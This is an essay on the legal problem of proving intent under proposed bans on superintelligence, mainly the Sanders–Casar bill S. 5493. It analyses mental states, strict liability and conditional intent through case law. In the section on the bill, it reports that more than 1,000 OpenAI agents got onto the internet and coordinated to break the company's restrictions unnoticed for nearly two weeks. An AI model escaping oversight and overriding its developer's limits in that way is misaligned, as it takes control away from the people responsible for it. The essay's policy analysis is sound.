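# Proving intent to build superintelligence under a ban

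## What superintelligence bans forbid and where intent comes in

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and for about a decade people worried about such systems mostly debated whether they could be controlled. Since 2025, some of them have argued that the law should forbid building one, and some members of the US Congress have now joined them.

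Nobody has yet built superintelligence, so the people who apply a ban on it would mostly be judging unfinished projects. The companies most likely to build it also make ordinary AI products, with the same staff, chips and methods. Much therefore depends on what a developer is trying to make and whether anyone can prove it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

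As law, the Statement leaves nearly everything open, including who would judge the consensus and what a developer would have to want or know to break the prohibition. A petition doesn't need to settle these questions. The organisers' short preamble identifies the worrying projects by the goals that leading AI companies have announced, but enforcement could rely on that method only as long as companies keep announcing them.

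### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence under federal law. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justified the bill largely by citing recent failures to control AI. Its main example was an incident in July, when more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. The office said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

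The sponsors introduced the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Al Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause applies to systems whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. People who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

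Sanders and Casar changed their description of superintelligence between announcing their bill and introducing it. Their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" people at cognitive work in a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that "can easily be modified" to do so. Their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Under both versions, a system also counts as superintelligence if it has the capabilities to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

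The edits narrow the definition of superintelligence. "Match or exceed" covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that equals human reasoning, but "exceeds" does not. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model, Astra, that its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor could have argued that Astra was superintelligence under the earlier wording, but under the later wording she would have to show that it surpasses people in most domains. The sponsors' press release also no longer includes the phrase about easy modification, though the bill may still contain it. That phrase would have covered a developer who stopped just short of building superintelligence. Without it, the case against that developer would probably have to rest on what it intended to build next.

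The release refers to developing and deploying superintelligence. The bill's text, as quoted by its critic Del Schlangen in the magazine Reason (November 2026), forbids more acts and covers more systems. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and using the system only inside the company counts as deploying it. The bans on funding and possession extend to people who never train a model, such as investors and, arguably, cloud providers that store a model's parameters. For them, what they knew about the project may be the only thing that separates a crime from ordinary business.

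The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, but Landes reported afterward that both bills were still in committee. They lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Casar has also talked of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. When an interviewer asked how that would work, he referred to the September bill, which, according to Schlangen, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

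### What a prosecutor has to prove

To convict someone of a crime, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence. The most basic elements are the act, which is what the accused did, and the mental state (*mens rea*), which is what the accused wanted, knew or disregarded while doing it. In American drug law, for example, possessing cocaine is an offence, but possessing it with intent to distribute is a much more serious one, even though the physical act is the same. Few dealers confess, so prosecutors usually prove intent from evidence such as the quantity of the drug, scales and small bags.

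Scales and bags are circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which a judge or jury infers an aim. Direct evidence is a statement of the aim, such as a text message offering to sell drugs or an AI company's board paper that names superintelligence as the goal of the next training run. American law doesn't rank one above the other. In *Holland v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court called circumstantial evidence intrinsically no different from testimony. In 1973 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, declined to require a special warning to juries about circumstantial evidence.

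A company's use of the term "superintelligence" can also be weaker evidence of intent than it looks. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, published by Common Dreams, reported that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". If contractors adopt the term, a memo about a firm's "super intelligence programme" may show only that the firm sells software to the government.

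How sure the decision-maker must be depends on the kind of case. In most civil cases, the party bringing the claim must show that it is more likely than not to be true. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the US Constitution requires this for every fact that makes up the crime, including the mental state. English judges tell juries that they must be sure of guilt. Courts generally refuse to put a percentage on the criminal standard, but 70% would clearly fall short. So if the evidence shows a 70% chance that a company is aiming at superintelligence, a regulator could win a civil order to stop the work, but a prosecutor should fail to get a conviction.

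A project's size is very weak evidence of intent to build superintelligence if innocent projects are just as large, even though it can look incriminating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five of the largest AI projects aims at superintelligence. An investigator learns that one of them has used more than 10^25 operations, which is true of every project with that aim and nine in ten without it. The probability that this project has the aim rises from 20% to about 22%. Suppose she instead finds an internal email of a kind that turns up in half of the projects with the aim and one in fifty of the rest. The probability then rises from 20% to about 86%, which comfortably meets the civil standard but probably not the criminal one.

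### Why the aim of a project matters

An enforcer who ignored developers' aims and waited for the forbidden system to appear might act too late. The sponsors' new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but their definition includes systems capable of overthrowing the federal government, and it would be imprudent to count on the department being able to destroy one of those. The developer also might not raise the alarm in time, if OpenAI's delay in July is any guide.

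Enforcement therefore has to start earlier, with plans, hires and training runs, but at that stage it is hard to say whether a company is "developing" superintelligence. If developing means finishing it, the law applies too late to prevent it. If developing includes the work that leads up to it, someone must decide which work counts, and that depends on where the project is heading.

The law of attempt raises the same difficulty. The sponsors would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions. American criminal law normally requires an attempt to include both intent to commit the completed offence and a substantial step towards it, and the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 in England also requires intent. Congress can write a different rule, and Schlangen reports that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. But unless Congress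 clearly does so, a prosecutor who charges an attempt to build superintelligence would have to prove that somebody meant to build it.

Outsiders can't easily tell what an AI company is aiming for, because training improves many abilities together. A company that wants AI to design its own successor trains a model on code, probably the same code that another company uses to build a programming assistant for sale. The company selling the assistant may also start trying to build AI that designs its own successor, without changing anything that a visitor to its data centre could see.

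Evidence from late 2026 suggests that this worry is more than theoretical. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI within research and development. Staff who use AI tools to work faster, as people in many industries do, may also be moving along the path that Casar wants to close, whether or not anyone in the company has adopted superintelligence as a goal.

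### Bans on a result, a purpose or an input

How much anyone needs to prove about intent depends on what the ban forbids. A ban on a result forbids the finished system, as the permanent part of the Sanders and Casar bill does. Intent can then be almost irrelevant, because the test is whether the system exceeds human performance across most domains. Someone still has to choose the domains and the humans to compare it with, and a court would presumably hear rival experts on both. The larger problem, as already described, is that the ban applies in full only once the system it was meant to prevent exists. It may also be unfair to hold a developer liable if it trains what it takes to be an ordinary model and gets a much more capable one than it expected.

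A ban based on purpose can apply before the banned thing exists. The federal biological weapons statute forbids knowingly developing a biological agent "for use as a weapon", so investigators can act long before there is a weapon, and a vaccine laboratory can lawfully keep the same microbe. A ban on developing AI for the purpose of reaching superintelligence would work similarly and would leave most dual-purpose research alone. However, the whole case would rest on evidence of purpose, much of which the accused writes and stores. Purpose would also be harder to prove than in a biological weapons case, because using a pathogen as a weapon is a separate activity from making a vaccine and leaves separate traces, whereas superintelligence would be more of the same general ability that customers already pay for.

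Limits on a measurable input avoid the question of intent. The usual input is computing power, which a regulator can calculate from the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran, without reading a developer's emails. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second take 10^6 seconds, a little under twelve days, to reach 10^25 operations. (Real clusters run below their peak speed and need longer.) The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure, 10^25, but only to presume that a model poses systemic risk and to impose extra duties on its provider. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, also uses computing limits in its draft international agreement. Sanders had already proposed a cruder limit in March 2026 in a Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026).

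An input limit is clear but poorly targeted. By common estimates GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the bill's limit is well below anything that people now call superintelligence. It would stop a large medical model as well as a dangerous one, though Casar says he wants AI's medical breakthroughs. It would also miss a project that matched the dangerous model's ability with less computing, which researchers keep finding ways to do.

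The sponsors combine a permanent ban on the result, a temporary pause above the input limit, and a ban on precursor characteristics. The precursor ban depends on what a system can do today, so on its face it requires no proof of what the developer intends. It relies on the words "could lead to" where a purpose ban would rely on intent. Schlangen's main objection is that those words cover too much. The sponsors' press release credits current models with the ability to hack into computers and to automate AI research, which are both on the list. If he is right, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already run, whatever those companies want. The sponsors might accept that while the pause lasts, since they want the work to stop anyway.

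The pause is supposed to end, however. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the rules that would replace it would require companies to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and to get its approval before deploying one publicly. Officials would then have to decide whether to believe what a company says it plans to build.

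## Choosing the mental state: purpose, knowledge, recklessness or strict liability

Officials need to decide whether to believe a company's account of its plans only if the offence depends on those plans. The drafters of a ban settle that when they choose its mental state. American drafters usually start from section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, a template the American Law Institute published in 1962. The Code isn't itself law, but many states have modelled their criminal codes on it and the Supreme Court often borrows its definitions.

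Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code ranks four mental states. A person acts purposely if causing the forbidden result is his "conscious object", and knowingly if he is aware that the result is "practically certain". He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result, and negligently if he should have noticed such a risk but didn't. Proof of a more blameworthy state satisfies the requirement for a lesser one, so a ban on reckless development also covers people who build superintelligence on purpose. Strict liability requires no mental state, and the Code allows it only for minor violations that carry no prison sentence.

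The Code also sets the required mental state separately for each element of an offence. A ban could require proof that a developer knew what its current model could do, but only that it was reckless about what the model's successors would become.

### Purpose

Under a ban on purposeful development, the prosecution must prove that building superintelligence was a conscious object of somebody at the company. Motive is irrelevant. A founder who hopes superintelligence will cure cancer has the same purpose in law as one who hopes it will keep him in power for life. Wanting superintelligence only as a way to make money also counts as purpose.

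A purpose requirement would miss a company that expects superintelligence only as a by-product. Suppose a company trains AI systems to do AI research because they cost less than human researchers. Its managers think these systems will probably improve their successors until the successors surpass people in most domains, but the managers don't want that and nobody is working towards it. The managers lack purpose under the Code's definition, however likely they think the outcome is. This gap is serious because the company might reach superintelligence about as fast as one that was trying to.

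English law narrows the gap slightly. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, the House of Lords held that a jury may find that a defendant intended a result if it was virtually certain to follow from his act and he realised this. Managers who think their work will probably lead to superintelligence would still not meet this test for intent.

A purpose requirement would also catch some people who pose no danger. An enthusiast who rents a few chips and publishes a manifesto about building superintelligence has the forbidden purpose, and American attempt law doesn't generally excuse people because their plans were hopeless. A drafter could exclude him by making a minimum amount of computing power an element of the offence.

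A prosecutor must show that superintelligence was one of the company's aims, though it need not be the only one. A company that wants both a better programming assistant and superintelligence has the forbidden purpose. That purpose is hard to prove when the research serves both aims, because wanting a better assistant could explain the same work. The company could also argue that it was trying to match human workers, not exceed them, and so was not pursuing superintelligence as defined. The Code has a further rule for conditional aims, such as building superintelligence only if it proves safe.

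### Knowledge

A ban on knowingly building superintelligence would require proof that the developer was practically certain of getting it, and at present hardly anyone could be. Much of the disagreement is about what will happen once AI systems can do AI research without people. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that such systems would make progress much faster, and uses an economic model to examine whether progress would keep accelerating. More automated researchers would find improvements sooner, but the remaining improvements would get harder to find. In the model, progress accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

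If the offense required knowledge, a prosecutor would have to prove that the accused was practically certain the project would produce superintelligence. A jury should therefore acquit an engineer who put the chance at 80%. Knowledge would become easier to prove as the project neared completion, but by then a prosecution might come too late to prevent superintelligence.

Knowledge of existing facts is much easier to prove. A company can test whether its model can automate AI research, and it can calculate how much computing power it has used. So a knowledge requirement suits a ban on precursor characteristics or a limit on inputs better than it suits a ban on superintelligence.

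But requiring knowledge does little to narrow an offence if everyone in the industry knowingly does what it forbids. Tennessee's SB 1493, which State Senator Becky Massey introduced in December 2025, would make it a Class A felony to "knowingly train" AI to simulate a human being. Class A felonies in Tennessee, which include second-degree murder, carry 15 to 60 years in prison. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) objects that imitating human conversation is the purpose of a chatbot, so every company that makes one would be committing a felony.

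"Knowingly" would probably work well in another part of the Tennessee bill, which covers AI that encourages suicide. A company whose AI does this despite training to the contrary hasn't knowingly trained it to do so, and a company that trained it to do so deliberately would deserve little sympathy. An offence of knowingly training AI to speed up AI research would have the same problem as the chatbot clause, because every company that sells a programming assistant knows that AI researchers use it.

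A knowledge requirement also gives companies a reason to avoid learning incriminating facts. American courts address this through the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a French firm's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness counts as knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This was a civil patent case, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, and lower courts have since used its test in criminal trials.

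An AI company seems to meet the test for willful blindness if it expects its model to be able to automate AI research and cancels the evaluation that would confirm this. A company that runs a weak evaluation in good faith doesn't meet the test, and neither does one that never thought to run an evaluation. A legal duty to test would cover both of these companies.

Wilful blindness is much less useful for proving knowledge of superintelligence itself, because a developer can only avoid learning facts about a system that already exists. American export regulations get around this by defining knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something will happen, and a drafter could copy that definition.

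### How weapons laws combine purpose and knowledge

The US biological weapons statute, 18 USC 175, has two main offences. The more serious is the ban already described on agents "for use as a weapon", which carries a maximum sentence of life. Congress defined that phrase to include any purpose that isn't peaceful. In 2001 it added an offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for knowingly possessing an agent "of a type or in a quantity" that a protective, research or other peaceful purpose doesn't reasonably justify. The prosecution has to prove that the accused knew he had the agent, but not that he meant to use it as a weapon. The jury decides whether a peaceful purpose reasonably justifies what he had.

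A peaceful-purpose test can bring harmless people under investigation. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, under the US biological weapons statute after police noticed laboratory equipment and bacteria in his house. He was growing the bacteria for art exhibitions. A grand jury indicted him only for mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained them, and a judge threw out the indictment in 2008. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 uses a similar test for agents and toxins, but its maximum sentence is life.

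A drafter could write the same kind of offence for AI, covering any system whose type or scale no permitted purpose reasonably justifies. A prosecutor wouldn't need evidence of what anyone wanted. But the biological version works because peaceful research usually needs only small amounts of a pathogen, so a large stock is hard to explain. An AI company can justify almost any scale by pointing to customers who pay for better models. The offence would be most useful against a company that kept a very large system to itself and had no plan to sell it, although even that company could say it used the system to run its business.

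The sponsors of S. 5493 say in a press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, that the bill's 20-year maximum is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties are only loosely similar. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a person who knowingly participates in developing an atomic weapon without government authority faces at least 25 years. A 20-year maximum does apply to wilfully participating in the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power.

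Both nuclear offences require the accused to know what he is taking part in, but the bill's penalties don't. The knowledge requirement lets few people escape liability in the nuclear case. The Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon by the device's principal purpose, which excludes power reactors, and hardly anyone could help to develop one without noticing. A company, however, could plausibly train a model with a prohibited trait and find out months later.

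### Recklessness and the penalties in S. 5493

The bill's criminal penalties require at least recklessness. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law" could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. Schlangen, in Reason, describes the decision-makers as policymakers at federally chartered AI companies. The companies themselves could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected to the violation.

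Employees who don't make decisions would apparently not go to prison for violating the ban. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that they would be barred from the industry for ten years. Taken together, these accounts imply an odd ranking, in which an executive who ignored a risk could get 20 years, as could an academic with no connection to an AI company, while an engineer who deliberately helped to build superintelligence would only be barred from the industry. The sponsors may have reasoned that engineers who don't fear prison are more likely to report their employers.

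Under the Code's definition of recklessness, the prosecution would have to prove that the executive was aware of a risk that the system would be a prohibited one and went ahead anyway. Ignoring the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding person would do in the same position. This covers the managers who expect superintelligence as a by-product, if they think the risk is substantial. An executive who sincerely believes that superintelligence is science fiction could be convicted only under a negligence standard or strict liability.

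Much of the argument at trial would be about whether the risk was unjustifiable. The Code's official commentary gives the example of a surgeon who is justified in performing an operation that will probably kill the patient, because the patient has no safer chance of survival. AI companies would likewise argue that their models help develop drugs, or that a less careful rival would otherwise build superintelligence first. The jury would then have to decide whether AI progress is worth the danger, which Congress was supposed to have decided by passing the ban.

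Congress could keep juries from weighing a project's benefits against its risks by declaring that no commercial or scientific benefit justifies a substantial risk of building superintelligence. Juries would still have to decide which risks are substantial. A 1% chance of creating a system that can overthrow the government might be, even though a 1% chance of denting a parked car isn't. English law is a little easier on prosecutors because the risk doesn't have to be substantial. Since *R v G* (2003), a defendant is reckless if he is aware of a risk and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances he knows of, to take it.

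Recklessness is a poor way to separate superintelligence projects from general AI progress, since a company building an ordinary commercial model may also be aware that its work risks creating superintelligence. It is better at separating companies that limit this risk from companies that ignore it. That may be enough for legislators who care more about AI companies' conduct than their goals.

Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties extend beyond intentional violations. The best reply is that recklessness is a normal basis for serious punishment. A driver who kills a pedestrian in a street race can go to prison for years without having wanted to hurt anyone. Under the Code, recklessness is enough for conviction when a statute names no mental state. A ban that required intent would also have little force against the companies that most worry its supporters, because those companies could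 say, perhaps truthfully, that they were only trying to make useful products.

I think this reply works for superintelligence and much less well for precursor characteristics.

The first of the bill's six precursor characteristics is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company sees a 30% chance that its next model will have this capacity, and a 1% chance that a model with the capacity would lead to superintelligence. The chance that the training run leads to superintelligence is then 0.3%, which a jury might not call substantial. But the company would break the law as soon as the model had the capacity, so the relevant risk would be the 30%. An executive who ignored that risk could go to prison, even though the chance of superintelligence was only 0.3%.

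A drafter could fix this by requiring knowledge for precursor characteristics and recklessness for superintelligence. Companies would then have less reason to test their models, so the law would also need to require testing.

Executives may also be unsure what the law covers, even when they know what their model can do. Schlangen notes that people could disagree about whether the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a civil case about insurers' use of credit reports, the Supreme Court held that a company doesn't recklessly violate a statute if it follows a reasonable reading of it, even a mistaken one. If courts applied this rule to S. 5493, a careful legal memo might protect an executive until a court or the new department settled what the words mean.

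Legislators can also use recklessness to protect developers. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill filed in February, would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, accept the European Union's safety requirements, or make a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Victims could no longer win by proving ordinary negligence, the usual basis for an American injury claim. The bill concerns harm rather than development, so a company could set out to build superintelligence and keep the shield until harm occurred.

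### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the prosecution must prove only that the accused committed the prohibited act, so the accused cannot use the research's other purposes as a defence. Strict liability covers a developer whose model turns out more capable than expected, and a university that downloads a model without knowing what it can do. It does not cover a project that stays just below the legal threshold, even if the project aims to build superintelligence.

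Supporters of strict liability can argue that if developers are liable whether or not they knew about a dangerous capability, they have a strong reason to look for one before training goes too far. Critics can answer that a company can't look for a capability in a model it hasn't trained yet, so it could only be safe by staying well short of the legal limit. How much this objection matters depends on how clearly the ban defines that limit.

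The bill's limit on computing power is clear. "Exceeds human cognitive performance" across most domains is much less clear, and "could lead to" superintelligence is even less so. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down similar wording in a Pennsylvania law that made doctors who performed abortions criminally liable if they failed to protect a fetus that "may be viable". The Court found the provision too vague, partly because a doctor could be guilty after an honest mistake about a question on which experts disagreed. The Court has since overruled *Roe v. Wade*, but the reasoning about vagueness in *Colautti* didn't depend on a right to abortion. A developer who faced prison for misjudging what a model could lead to would have a similar objection.

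Strict liability fits fines more naturally than criminal penalties. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill that would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme, sets a penalty of at least $1 million for each day that a company deploys an advanced AI system without complying. Legisletter's *S. 2938* mentions no mental state in its summary of the penalty. It is simple to check whether a company has submitted its system for testing, and a company that forgot can pay a fine without being labelled a criminal.

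### When a statute names no mental state

If Congress left the mental state out of a criminal ban, American courts would probably supply one. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector took spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge wouldn't let him argue this to the jury. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction, holding that an offence like theft requires criminal intent even if Congress doesn't mention it in the statute. The Court recognised an exception for regulatory offences that protect public health and safety, which usually carry light penalties.

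*Staples v. United States* (1994) is closer to the AI case. Harold Staples owned a rifle that someone had modified to fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun under federal law. He said it had never fired automatically while he had it. The statute did not specify a mental state, but the Court held that the government had to prove he knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun. The justices relied on the long tradition of lawful gun ownership and on the ten-year maximum sentence, which they thought too harsh for an offence without fault.

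Millions of people use AI models lawfully, and a model with a hidden ability to hack computers looks much like one without it. A court that followed *Staples* would therefore probably require proof that a developer, or anyone else who possessed the model, knew about the ability. The government might cite *United States v. Freed* (1971), in which the Court didn't require proof that a man knew his hand grenades were unregistered, because nobody would expect owning grenades to be innocent. Superintelligence may be more like a grenade than a rifle. But Freed knew that he had grenades, so even this precedent gives little support for convicting a developer who didn't know its system was superintelligent.

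British courts also presume that Parliament intends serious offences to require a guilty mind, but they have been readier to make exceptions. In *Gammon v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1984), the Privy Council, hearing an appeal from Hong Kong, accepted strict liability in a case about unsafe building work. It reasoned that a statute on public safety can displace the presumption if strict liability would make people more careful. The same argument could come up if Britain bans superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes a bill that the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law.

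In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who charge a doctor with unlawful prescribing must prove that he knew or intended that his prescriptions were unauthorised. The Court relied partly on the wording of the drug statute, which punishes people who act "knowingly or intentionally". Under S. 5493, an executive who wrongly believed that a federal approval covered her company's new model might have a defence, but she would lose it if she had noticed a serious chance that it didn't and gone ahead without checking.

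## Developers who would build superintelligence only if it proved safe

Companies usually say something like "we will build superintelligence only if it is safe", and one start-up, Safe Superintelligence Inc., has put that condition in its name. If a prosecutor had to prove that such a company intended to build superintelligence, the company's lawyers could argue that intending to build it only if it is safe is not the intent the law forbids.

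The defence matters only where the charge depends on an aim, so it is no use against a limit on computing power.

### Holloway and the carjackers

Criminal defendants have made similar arguments before, and the leading American case is the US Supreme Court's *Holloway v. United States* (1999). François Holloway and an accomplice stole cars from their drivers at gunpoint. The federal carjacking statute covered only people who took a car "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". The accomplice testified that they planned to steal the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used his gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". Holloway argued that the statute applied only to carjackers whose sole and unconditional purpose was to kill or maim.

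The Court rejected this by seven votes to two, holding that an intent to harm the driver if necessary was enough. Holloway's reading would have excluded most of the conduct Congress obviously meant to prohibit. The Court also presumed that Congress knew the leading cases on conditional intent. In one of them, *People v. Connors* (1912), an Illinois court upheld a union organiser's conviction for assault with intent to kill. He had pointed a gun at a worker and threatened to shoot unless the man took off his overalls and quit work.

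In *Holloway*, the Court looked at the carjacker's state of mind at the precise moment he demanded or took the car. For a developer, the equivalent moment might be the start of a training run. If the model later turned out to be safe, that wouldn't change what the company intended when it began. The Court added that a robber who is only bluffing when he threatens to shoot lacks the intent. By the same logic, a company's claim that it would stop doesn't help it if it never would.

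The developer is in one way worse placed than Holloway. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that in ordinary English "intent" never covers a purpose that depends on something the speaker hopes won't happen. Holloway presumably hoped that no driver would resist, but the developer hopes to satisfy its condition and is spending money to do so.

Justice Thomas's dissent in *Holloway v. United States* (1999) may be more useful to the defence. He pointed out that the federal criminal code, unlike some state codes, has no general section defining intent to include conditional intent. The majority in *Holloway* interpreted one statute, so a company could argue that Congress meant something different in a ban on superintelligence.

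### The exception in the Model Penal Code

The company's best argument comes from section 2.02(6) of the Model Penal Code, under which a conditional purpose still counts as purpose "unless the condition negatives the harm or evil sought to be prevented" by the law. A man who breaks into a house meaning to take the silver only if the owners are asleep is a burglar, because their being asleep doesn't protect the silver. A man who picks up a coat at a party, meaning to keep it only if it is his, doesn't intend to steal.

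Hawaii adopted the rule in 1972. The official commentary on *Conditional intent*, a section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, predicts that cases in which the condition removes the harm "will not be many". Superintelligence could be one of them, depending on what harm the ban is supposed to prevent. If the harm is a machine that escapes human control, a company that would build only a controllable one does not intend to cause it. If Congress wants nobody to build superintelligence at all, requiring proof of safety first does not remove the harm, just as a thief's plan to steal silver only if its owners are asleep does not remove the harm of theft.

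### How the wording of a ban decides the question

The permanent ban in S. 5493 covers any AI that outperforms people in most domains, whether or not it is dangerous. A company that wanted to build a perfectly obedient superintelligence would therefore still want to build something the bill bans.

The company's lawyers might cite the sponsors' explanations of the bill. In his Senate office's announcement, Sanders said he wanted to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar spoke of AI "too powerful to control". If loss of control is the harm, the company's condition would remove it. But Sanders also objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and in the release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans". A superintelligence that always obeyed its owner would not prevent these harms and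 could make them worse. A court would probably reject the defence, though the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind the private member's bill in Britain, comes close to including that sentence. It needs such a sentence more than the American bill does, because it defines superintelligence by danger, as an AI system that can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Under clause 7(3), people accused of intentional development can't defend themselves by saying that they meant to produce "benefits of any kind", or that they followed codes of practice or voluntary commitments to limit the risk. No clause lifts the ban if scientists agree that superintelligence has become safe.

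A company could still argue that its controls would make the system unable to defeat the authorities, so the system it planned to build wasn't superintelligence as the draft defines it. Because the definition depends on what a system "can" do, the controls would have to remove the ability itself. A system that could defeat the army but would never try to would still count as superintelligence.

Safety measures matter more under the draft's second offence, which covers reckless disregard of the risk of developing superintelligence. The court must consider any extra precautions the company took, except those meant to manage the dangers of superintelligence once it exists. A rule that stopped training when a model reached a certain ability would help the company's case, but a secure building for the finished system would not.

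The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence proposes a ban that would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Under such a ban, a company that planned to build superintelligence only after the ban was lifted would have a lawful plan. But a company would still have the forbidden purpose if it planned to build as soon as its own tests came out well, because it would be prepared to go ahead without scientific agreement or public support.

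Even if a company's condition for building superintelligence matches the ban's condition for allowing it, that protects only its plan to build. If the ban also covers development work, a company that trains towards superintelligence while it waits is already breaking the law.

### The English approach in Saik

English courts would probably treat the safety condition much as the Supreme Court treated Holloway's. In *R v Saik* (2006), the House of Lords heard an appeal by a man who ran a bureau de change in London. According to Casemine's *Saik v R*, he had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money, but only on the basis that he suspected, but did not know, that the money came from crime. Lord Nicholls said that people who agree to rob a bank if the coast is clear have still conspired to rob it. He made an exception for fanciful conditions. Someone who agrees to commit an offence if he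 manages to climb Mount Everest without oxygen doesn't really intend to commit it.

If building superintelligence were an offence, executives who agreed to build it once it proved safe would be conspirators. They could argue that proving it safe was so unlikely that they did not really intend to build it, but they would then have to explain why the company was paying for people to try.

The Lords quashed Saik's conviction for a different reason. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's summary, *R v Abdul Rahman Saik* (2006), he didn't know that the money would be the proceeds of crime when he came to convert it, and so he didn't intend it to be. Reasonable grounds for suspicion were enough for the laundering offence itself but not for conspiracy to commit it. The Court of Appeal later explained that courts had been wrong to assume that the two offences required the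 same mental state.

Baroness Hale dissented. She thought Saik had a conditional intention to launder, because he meant to exchange the money even if it was criminal. The difference could matter to executives who agree on a training run that they suspect will produce superintelligence and who would carry on if it did. They intend to build it on Hale's approach, but probably not under the majority's approach, which would leave a prosecutor to rely on an offence of recklessness instead of conspiracy.

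### Which conditions make a difference

Lord Nicholls observed that every agreement about the future has conditions, spoken or not. Scholars have tried to work out which ones matter.

Gregory Klass, a law professor at Georgetown, discussed conditional intent in "A Conditional Intent to Perform" (2009), which is about people who make promises they don't intend to keep. Nobody intends to keep a promise under all circumstances, so Klass separates background conditions, which a person takes for granted when he plans, from foreground conditions, which he treats as open. A builder who promises to start on Monday takes it for granted that the house will still be standing. If he privately means to start only if no better job comes along, that is a foreground condition, and he has misled his customer.

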